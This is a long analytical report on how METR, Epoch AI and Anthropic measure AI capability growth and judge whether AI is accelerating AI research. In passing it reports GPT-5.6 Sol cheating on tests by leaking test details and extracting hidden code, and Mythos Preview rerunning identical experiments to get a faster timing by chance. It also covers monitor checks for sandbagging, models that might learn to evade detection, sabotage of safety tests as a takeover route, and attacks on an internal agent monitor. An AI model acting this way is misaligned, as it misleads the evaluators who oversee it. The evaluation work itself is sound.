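| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

The agreement between the two scales means that someone with a view about which time horizon is dangerous can convert that horizon into an index score, at least within the range that both scales cover. It also means that if a model is low on both, the second result adds only a little evidence to the first, because both probably reflect much the same general ability, and both leave out much the same kinds of work.

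The argument from pace depends on how reliably an index shows a change in slope. Ho and colleagues tested this by simulating histories in which capabilities suddenly began to rise two, four or eight times as fast. They fitted two straight lines with a break between them, and declared an acceleration if the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first. With moderate noise, and with all models speeding up, they could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But in histories with no acceleration, they still detected one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. They recommend using the method with other evidence, to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

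On real data, the procedure placed a break in April 2024. The best models gained 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it. The ratio of these slopes is 1.95, just short of the factor of two that Ho and colleagues were looking for. The break came several months before the rise of reasoning models. The ratio alone does not show what caused the speedup, so the argument from pace still needs premise P4, which concerns other causes.

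Computing power is one such cause. Over the whole period, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would have added around 0.3 of that even if the computing power used for training had stayed the same. The estimate is rough (0.1 to 0.5) because it depends on how much capability a given increase in computing power adds, which they could measure only in three families of Meta's Llama models.

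### Anthropic's version

Anthropic copied Epoch AI's code and added its own benchmarks to make the AECI, which it used in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the online note *Epoch AI*, the AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. The internal and public results are only sparsely linked, so AECI scores don't exactly match public ones.

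Anthropic can keep its internal benchmarks private, which makes the answers less likely to end up in training data. The companion entry *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that the method can place a model on the common scale using any subset of the benchmarks, so Anthropic doesn't have to run every model on every test.

How much the sparse link matters depends on which models are compared. Two recent Claude models that both took many internal tests can be compared mainly on those tests, and their order should be fairly secure. Comparing a Claude model with a rival's model that has only public results depends on the few models with both kinds of results. Those few models also determine how many index points a given gap on the internal tests is worth. If that conversion is off by 20%, every gap that rests on internal tests is off by about 20%. The error cancels out of a slope ratio if both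 slopes come from internal tests, but if the earlier slope comes from public benchmarks and the recent one from internal benchmarks, it could create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

Outsiders can't check which of these cases applies to a particular AECI score without the internal results. They also can't see how many of the hundreds of benchmarks are near-copies of one another. If a large share of them test coding, for example, the AECI weights coding heavily, and a model that improved mainly at coding would rise faster on the AECI than on the public index.

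### METR's November update

By May, METR could no longer measure the longest time horizons reliably. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new evidence under a title that describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Their appendices include diagnostics for the time horizon and document the modelling of another measure, the MCI.

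METR's task results can yield an ability score that doesn't depend on how long the tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian estimated one with item response theory, treating each task as a question and each AI as a test-taker. They also corrected the time horizons for the uneven way difficulty rises with task length, and the corrected estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's standard curve did. With an ability score, evaluators don't have to time people on tasks that take several weeks. The ceiling remains, though, because the score still requires tasks that some models pass and others fail.

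METR's update to its time horizon plot added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review. The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check, but results were much weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of its own research, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

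The evaluation-design task is hard to account for in any index built on the logistic formula. If every model scores zero on a task, its difficulty exceeds every model's capability by an unknown amount, and including it barely changes the models' relative scores. An index that includes the task could therefore rise for years because of gains in coding and mathematics, without any model getting better at designing evaluations, which automating AI research also requires.

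Epoch AI's own index has a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's actual work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, so the results can't show which ECI score would correspond to meeting it.

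## The argument that a model scores too low to be dangerous

METR made this argument most fully in its 2025 assessments of two OpenAI models. It tested GPT-5 before the model's release in August and measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its case that GPT-5 posed little autonomy risk had three premises: automating AI research and replicating autonomously both require abilities well beyond those of current systems; GPT-5's horizon was on trend and fell short of the required level by a reasonable margin; and METR found no strong reason in its other evidence to doubt the measurement.

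Either danger could arise inside OpenAI before it released a model, so METR wanted its conclusion to cover GPT-5's successors too. METR wrote in November that it had found incremental development beyond GPT-5 (a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5) very unlikely to produce either danger unless the trend broke dramatically or there was a risky change in how the models were built or what they could access.

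That definition makes the conclusion partly circular because it assumes that capabilities will not rise much. It also doesn't limit how many such gains OpenAI could make. On METR's January 2026 figures, the time horizon rose 77% from o3 to GPT-5, from 121 minutes to 214. Three more gains of 77% would take it to almost 20 hours. METR acknowledged the circularity and, for its next assessment, asked what OpenAI might reach in six months.

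### Six months ahead

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. This was between the predictions of two trends, one in which the horizon doubles every seven months and one in which it doubles every four. METR found that the model was on trend and then estimated how far the trend could go.

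METR resampled its data many times, each time getting a plausible horizon for the model and a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models. It then projected each pair forward as if the model had existed 60 days earlier, because OpenAI might have been using something equally capable internally for that long. For each future date, METR took the value that 97.5% of the projections stayed below, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR believed that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would also stay under 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its upper bound.

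The argument needs a margin wide enough for both measurement error and growth. If u is the upper end of the model's interval, m the number of months to cover, d the doubling time in months and T the level the danger requires, then the condition is

u × 2^(m/d) < T.

With METR's figures, m is eight: six months of development plus the 60 days that OpenAI might already have been ahead.

| Starting horizon | After 8 months, doubling every 7 months | After 8 months, doubling every 4 months |
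|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 42 minutes (central estimate) | 6.0 hours | 10.8 hours |
| 5 hours 50 minutes (upper end) | 12.9 hours | 23.3 hours |

Only the highest starting point combined with the faster trend gives a time horizon above 20 hours. METR's projection is lower, partly because it applies a single 97.5% cutoff to the horizon and growth rate together, and partly because it stops in April. Its bound was therefore cautious but left little margin.

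Such a margin also doesn't last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth on METR's revised 2026 chart at about tenfold a year. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours in a little over ten months, or in just over six months if it started at the upper end of the interval. To conclude that the horizon will stay below the dangerous level for the next six months, an evaluator would need the upper end to be less than a third of that level.

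METR made its forecast conditional on no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no especially large increase in computing power. It also noted that it had been projecting horizons for only about eight months, and that the trend might be less informative than it hoped.

### Could the measurement be too low?

Because the argument was meant to show that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was not dangerous, METR looked mainly for errors that would make the model seem weaker than it was. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and reviewers confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Seven tasks turned out to be broken or ambiguous, and leaving them out gave 3 hours 28 minutes. Both changes together gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR thought even this looked "far from concerning". That is reasonable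 for the model itself but harder to accept for the forecast, because on the four-month trend a horizon of 17.4 hours would pass 20 hours in less than a month.

METR allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's highest budget so far, but found only modest gains beyond five million. The model did worse with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold than with METR's, and its estimated horizon fell below an hour. METR also gave it two projects that METR thought would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, a stargazing planner and a text adventure game. The model and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had.

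To check that the suite could measure a much stronger model, METR constructed an imaginary agent with the best score any real agent had achieved on each task. Its horizon was about ten hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven problematic tasks. The suite could therefore measure horizons longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, but METR had not shown that it could measure a horizon of 20 hours, the level the forecast relied on.

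A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and that it uncovered many cases of cheating. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. Its monitor flagged seven for sandbagging, and reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. METR called its evidence on this point weak and said it was less confident than it would like to be.

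Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the developer hasn't trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. METR can't observe training, so it sent OpenAI a checklist of questions. OpenAI's answers included these assurances:

- It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities.
- It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- It had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically.
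- It knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results.
- It did not rely on the model for critical safety work.

METR assumed the answers were true without verifying them. OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound. This made METR more confident in the bound, but outsiders can't examine the information. Under the confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR reported that the staff had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

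The checks also had to fit a release schedule. METR had about two weeks with the model. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally rerun the tests, and two days later it sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

### Why 20 hours would not be enough

The forecast was useful only if both dangers require a time horizon longer than 20 hours. METR could not establish this by experiment, because no AI whose horizon it had measured had automated a research laboratory or replicated in the wild. It relied instead on examples, experience with earlier agents and an argument about supervision.

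METR's examples included tasks that a model with a 20-hour horizon would fail half the time, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, or setting up a service that runs language models and survives hardware failures. METR also expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, so agents would still fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks, such as building an expert player for a new board game. METR had very few tasks longer than 20 hours, and two of the five it listed, including the Flash game, were only ideas.

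For AI research automation, METR asked what it would take to make researchers ten times as fast. At that rate, an hour of work takes six minutes. If a researcher needs seven minutes to read, correct and understand what the AI wrote, the speedup can't exceed 8.6 times, even if the AI does its part instantly. METR thought detailed review would take more than a tenth of the original time in at least some areas. A tenfold speedup would therefore require automating engineering almost fully, with minimal oversight, and models that fail a fifth of their day-long tasks are too unreliable for that.

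This is a good reason to think that a tenfold speedup requires great reliability, but it doesn't give a number of hours. It also depends on people continuing to review the work in detail. If a program can score the result, as with code that only has to run faster, a laboratory could generate many attempts and keep the best without anyone reading the rest. The limit would then apply to less of the work.

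METR based its judgment about autonomous replication on the adversaries an AI would face. An AI that had to hide from fraud investigators and the police would need to reliably carry out much more complex operations than those in the tests.

### What a low score rules out

METR treated a model's results on its tasks as a rough upper bound on what the model could do in the world, though it did not claim that the tasks resembled either danger. It did so because agents had generally done better on software benchmarks than in messier settings. METR gave the example of agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. In its early 2025 study of experienced open-source developers, AI tools raised productivity little or not at all, even on short tasks, although the models of the time had horizons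 of about an hour.

If this pattern holds, low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that fails at tidy 20-hour software projects will probably also fail at messy ones of that size, but a model that succeeds at the tidy projects may still fail at the messy ones. A model that exceeds METR's 20-hour bound therefore loses one argument for its safety, but evaluators need other evidence to decide whether it is dangerous.

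The inference from a low score can still fail, because it depends on a pattern among past agents, and a model could be unusually good at something dangerous that the suite doesn't test. A model can also succeed at some tasks beyond its 50% horizon. If it has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task and its attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are far from independent, since models tend to pass or fail a given task consistently, so the true figure would usually be lower. Retrying is also much less useful to an AI that investigators would shut down after its first mistake than to one running experiments on a company's own computers. A low horizon is therefore better evidence against dangers that require long, unbroken reliability than against those that require only one success in many tries.

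The argument also covers only the two dangers it names. METR noted that AI might contribute to a takeover without either of them, by sabotaging work at an AI company. An agent that already writes a company's code could corrupt a safety test without acquiring servers or making anyone ten times as productive. METR had considered this risk for GPT-5 but left most of it out for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because it was having trouble specifying which kinds of sabotage to cover, and a convincing assessment might require much deeper work with the developer.

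### The margin runs out

The margin below 20 hours disappeared quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 later in November 2025, and METR initially estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval that reached 20 hours 25 minutes, according to the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. METR's forecast had covered only OpenAI's models, but the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous doesn't depend on which company built it. At the upper end of its interval, Opus 4.5 would have scored too high for the argument to apply, even with no allowance for growth. METR's longer suite brought the upper end back below 20 hours in January, but the interval for Opus 4.6 soon extended far beyond 20 hours.

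In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

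| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The same choice between failure and success changed the horizon by a factor of at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol, up from about 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

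METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, not on the model's time horizon. This evidence suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research.

That comparison with existing models is a weaker argument than the one METR made in 2025. It shows that a new model adds little risk, which is reassuring only if the existing models are below the threshold. If each release is a modest improvement on the last, an evaluator could clear every one this way even as later models passed the threshold. The 2025 argument avoided this problem by comparing each model with a fixed level. By November 2026, METR had used longer tasks to estimate the leading models' time horizon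 at about a work week, twice the bound it had used a year before.

METR also based its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol partly on the model's behavior. The model cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company then reported. This reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR warned that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR said that testing a model before release could not settle this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

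### From the model to the company

METR had already begun to seek such access. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described the GPT-5 assessment as the inspiration for extending risk assessment across the industry. A pilot in early 2026 then examined companies instead of single releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public.

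*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out the approach METR proposed in October 2026, which covers three topics within a company: alignment, control, and AI research acceleration. For alignment, assessors analyze the company's internal incidents and whether its training may be suppressing evidence of worse problems. For control, they ask whether AI agents working inside the company could do serious harm without being caught. For AI research acceleration, they assess how much faster capabilities are growing within the company because of automation.

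Sabotage, which METR had mostly set aside in November 2025, is now central, and autonomous replication no longer has its own heading. The evidence has also changed. For instance, METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Such findings help in judging whether a capable model could cause harm unnoticed, which a time horizon can't measure.

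METR still measures capabilities. It evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September and published the update by Kinniment and colleagues in November. A score is now one part of a wider judgment about a company, whereas in 2025 it was the main basis for the argument.

This wider judgment is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone could see the figure of 2 hours 42 minutes and dispute the 20-hour bound. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR did secure the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that, even with the full evidence, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and researchers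 at both organizations were significantly uncertain.

Some of that uncertainty comes from the state of the field. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that the risk is hard to bound confidently even over a period of months. METR's 2025 forecast had tried to bound it over six months.

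The new approach, however, can support a conclusion of low risk even when a model may be above the threshold. The argument from level can't, because it infers low risk from the model being below the threshold. With inside access, METR could call the risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models low even though it thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

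## The argument from a change in the pace of progress at Anthropic

An evaluator can read a doubling in the pace of progress off a chart, but can't check a threshold defined by a job that way. If scores on an index measure capability, the evaluator can divide the recent slope by an earlier one and compare this slope ratio with Anthropic's threshold of two. The argument from pace doesn't require anyone to decide which score is dangerous, as METR had to when it settled on 20 hours.

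Anthropic introduced this slope ratio in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, mainly to rule out acceleration by AI. Anthropic reasoned that if general capabilities are not speeding up, it can be reasonably sure that AI is not accelerating them. If they are speeding up, Anthropic still has to find out whether AI is responsible, and whether the gain in scores means that progress itself will be faster. In April the index showed progress speeding up, so Anthropic could not rule out acceleration by AI this way.

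### The bend at Mythos Preview

Anthropic plotted its models' scores on the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, against time. It used each model's best configuration and kept only the models that set a new record. It then split the series at one model, fitted a straight line to each part, and calculated the ratio of the slopes. It did this for each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

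A single strong model can produce nearly all of that range. When Anthropic later assessed Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, which put Mythos Preview 0.43 years, or about five months, ahead of the old trend.

Suppose the model at the split was exactly on the old line and came out k months before Mythos Preview. In those k months, Anthropic made k months of ordinary progress and gained another 5.1 months on top, so the slope ratio is

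R = (k + 5.1) / k.

| Months over which Anthropic gained the lead | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 (about the gap from Opus 4.6) | 3.6 |
| 4.4 (the gap from Opus 4.5) | 2.2 |
| 6 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1.4 |

Anthropic's own ratios differ somewhat from these because the models at the splits were not exactly on the line, and some of the later segments contained more than two models. The lead is the same in every row, and only the period changes. The threshold requires a 12-month lead gained within 12 months. A five-month lead is less than half of that, and whether it grows or stays the same depends on later models.

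Mythos Preview, the newest model, also has the least certain score, because most of the benchmarks in the index were below its level and few results could show how far above them it was. The ratio in the 4.4-month row would fall to about 1.8 if the model's true score were two points lower and rise to about 2.6 if it were two points higher. Anthropic reported that the old trend had been steady enough for a real departure to show up, and that the slopes stayed relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks or models, but neither check makes up for having so few points after the split.

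Opus 4.7, the next model Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend line, or less than a month ahead of it. Anthropic considered that within the error of the historical trend. Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, which counts only record scores, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview. This method quickly reflects a jump but leaves out a later model that falls back to the old trend.

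### Anthropic's reasons for not crediting AI

When Anthropic attributed the bend to factors other than AI-accelerated research, its policy counted only acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic argued that a laboratory's overall pace also depends on staff, tools and computing power, so a threshold based on that pace alone could be triggered even if AI were not speeding up AI development.

Anthropic's main reason for placing Mythos Preview below the threshold was that, in daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, made this judgment after talking to employees and observing their work. The system card gives examples of the model's failures. When a user asked whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row, the model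 gave two confident, contradictory explanations and ran the test that settled the question only after the user told it to. Another time, after it had finished making a program faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to try to get a faster measurement by chance.

These failures are only indirect evidence about what caused the bend. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, so much of the research behind it must have relied on earlier models. If Mythos Preview could not replace researchers, its weaker predecessors presumably couldn't either. But AI can speed up research without replacing anyone. Anthropic thought it unlikely by default that AI could dramatically accelerate its work without being able to replace many senior researchers, unless the AI had extreme specialized abilities, which Anthropic expected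 to notice.

METR (2026) raised a related objection to Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February. In a review published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, partly because the report did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

Opus 4.7 is some evidence for Anthropic's explanation. If AI had sped up all of the company's research by early 2026, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, but it barely rose above the old trend. This suggests the jump came from something particular to Mythos Preview. AI could still have contributed, because Anthropic may have used different amounts of computing power to train the two models, and a new research method can take months to affect a finished model.

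### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic returned to the question in its August 2026 Risk Report. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident by then because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...".

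Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was closer to the threshold, at just below two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

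Readers of the public version would have learned that Anthropic was below its threshold, but not that its estimate was so close to two that a small change in method could reverse that conclusion.

In its review of the report's section on automated research, published on 5 November, METR called the risk low but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold". These judgments are compatible because Anthropic designed the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast. Declaring the crossing a few months late therefore matters mainly because it shortens the warning.

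### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published its own assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. They did not request access to the unreleased models.

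METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR stressed that this was uncertain and wrote that it would not be surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 times or three times the earlier one. The team's conclusion also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and the slope ratio is the part of the argument that outsiders can examine most closely.

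### Whether the slope changed

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of two is well inside that interval, so the index alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

The interval is also too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and not the choice of models or the assumptions used to build the index. When METR varied its analysis, for example by changing the assumed spread of difficulty among tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would mean that Anthropic was making almost three years of progress in one.

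Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, an important advantage over anyone working from public releases. METR dated each model from the day that most employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a single jump in capabilities at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old pace. The internal models make that hard to believe. After a single jump, later models would stay about five months ahead of the old trend, whereas at 1.9 times the old pace, the lead would grow to nearly 11 months after a year. Mowshowitz notes that with the latest internal models included, the estimated ratio of the new pace to the old rose to about 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had given in an earlier system card.

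Progress may also have jumped and then continued at a faster pace, in which case a fit with no jump overstates the change in slope. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's published graph under several assumptions. With a jump at Mythos Preview, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the faster period began ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research. These are one reader's fits to a graph with few points and wide error bars, but a jump is a natural assumption given how far Mythos Preview was ahead of Opus 4.7. Both fits show acceleration, with a ratio below two.

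The ratio depends as much on the earlier trend as on the recent one. According to dprkay, the recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15. If the earlier trend were 13.6, as in Anthropic's spring analysis, the ratio would be 2.1. If it were 16.4, the figure Anterola and colleagues used, the ratio would be 1.8. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may have refitted the index in the meantime, but a difference of less than three points a year in the earlier trend is enough to move the result across the threshold.

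METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. It offered two possible explanations for the difference. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or other developers may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores exaggerate what the models can do and 1.4 may be too low. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence from outside the index.

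Progress can also accelerate in ways other than a straight line with one bend. In its tests for acceleration, Epoch AI compares several shapes, including a single straight line, a line with one bend, and curves that steepen continuously. It allows a bend only if the better fit outweighs a statistical penalty for the added complexity. If the true curve steepens continuously, the ratio of the new pace to the old depends on which periods the evaluator compares, and the current pace is faster than the average since October 2025. This is close to dprkay's hypothesis that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached about twice the old one.

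The evidence favors a real and lasting increase in slope. The unreleased models are strong evidence against a single jump, and even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is above one. The size of the increase is much less certain. Any value from about 1.4 to somewhat above two seems defensible from the public figures, and the threshold falls inside that range.

### What changed it

METR confidently ruled out the explanation that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster than before. This matters because computing power is the most obvious alternative to AI as a cause. Other explanations remain possible, such as hiring, more computing power for experiments, or a research advance that would have happened anyway.

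METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. It called the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had not reached a consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

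If AI's share grew from modest to dominant within a year, the overall pace should have kept rising unless the other causes faded at the same time. Yet the main fit assumes one constant slope from October 2025 onward. Perhaps Anthropic made a one-time advance in late 2025, and AI became the main cause of the faster pace as the effect of that advance faded. Or the pace may have risen in stages, as dprkay suspects, and the straight line averages over them. Growing help from AI would be a reason to expect further acceleration, but a one-time advance would not.

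If AI did cause most of the acceleration, it must have helped researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026) estimated how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The three-step estimate treats progress as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** If computing power and algorithms each normally contribute a threefold gain a year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain overall. With computing power still contributing only threefold, algorithms have to contribute a 27-fold gain, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Cotra's range, which allows for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it, is two to three times the usual rate.
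2. **From algorithms to researchers' work.** Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, output grows with the square root of labor. Doubling output then takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. **From the start of the speedup to now.** Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the uplift needed today at roughly tenfold, while stressing that it could be substantially more or less.

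Tenfold is about where AI research automation begins under METR's working definition. Anthropic staff gave a similar figure, about 12, in informal polls, though METR treated these as very loose evidence. The agreement proves little, because the estimate assumes that AI caused the speedup and its middle step depends on a simple model of research.

Anyone who doubts that AI multiplied researchers' work this much needs another explanation for the faster progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew much faster, either AI provided a great deal of extra labor or Anthropic got more progress from the same research effort than people expected. Davidson thinks AI provided much more labor than expected, and takes this as evidence against the most extreme view of computing bottlenecks, which holds that extra labor barely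 helps unless computing power grows faster too.

METR's findings also weaken Anthropic's April assumption that AI was unlikely, by default, to come close to doubling the pace of progress by helping people rather than replacing them. METR reported that AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Yet if METR's 80% is roughly right, AI had already come close to doubling the pace. Anthropic's conclusion about the original bend has held up better, since METR also found that other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

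The redactions leave the largest gap in the attribution to AI. A reader can refit the published AECI graph, as dprkay did, but can't repeat the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. The material METR saw but could not describe publicly included estimates of algorithmic progress and what Bot Mutiny calls key intermediate measures. Anthropic also removed the details of the non-AI factors, so one researcher's preferred explanation appears in the public version only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

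Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check might have shown whether a shift of resources toward capabilities contributed to the acceleration.

### Whether the threshold is met

Even a precise slope ratio and a known cause would not show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The policy compares the current pace with both the fastest earlier rate and the rate expected without significant help from AI. It also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

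METR's figures probably satisfy the condition about automation, since a share of 80% is substantial and the policy requires only plausibility. Cotra summarizes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause, and concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. On that summary, METR's estimate of "around twice" just meets the threshold, provided that progress from March 2024 to October 2025 was as fast as in any earlier period. If it was unusually slow, as METR thought possible, Anthropic would have to compare its current pace with a faster one.

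The threshold is harder to meet when the current pace is compared with the pace *without AI*. Suppose Anthropic's pace is exactly twice the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.67. With the same split between causes, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one for AI to have doubled it. That value is within METR's broad range of 1.3 to 3 but above its central estimate.

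The result is sensitive to the 80% guess. At 100%, the speedup relative to the past equals the speedup relative to a world without AI. At 50%, a doubling of the overall pace would be only 1.33 times the rate without AI. Dividing the recent slope by the old one measures only the speedup relative to the past.

The index also measures a narrower range of abilities than the policy covers. Anthropic's threshold concerns aggregate AI capabilities, while METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks with gradable results. METR was uncertain how far the gains extend to broader work. If models are improving more slowly at open-ended work, the doubling may apply only to the abilities that are easiest to test.

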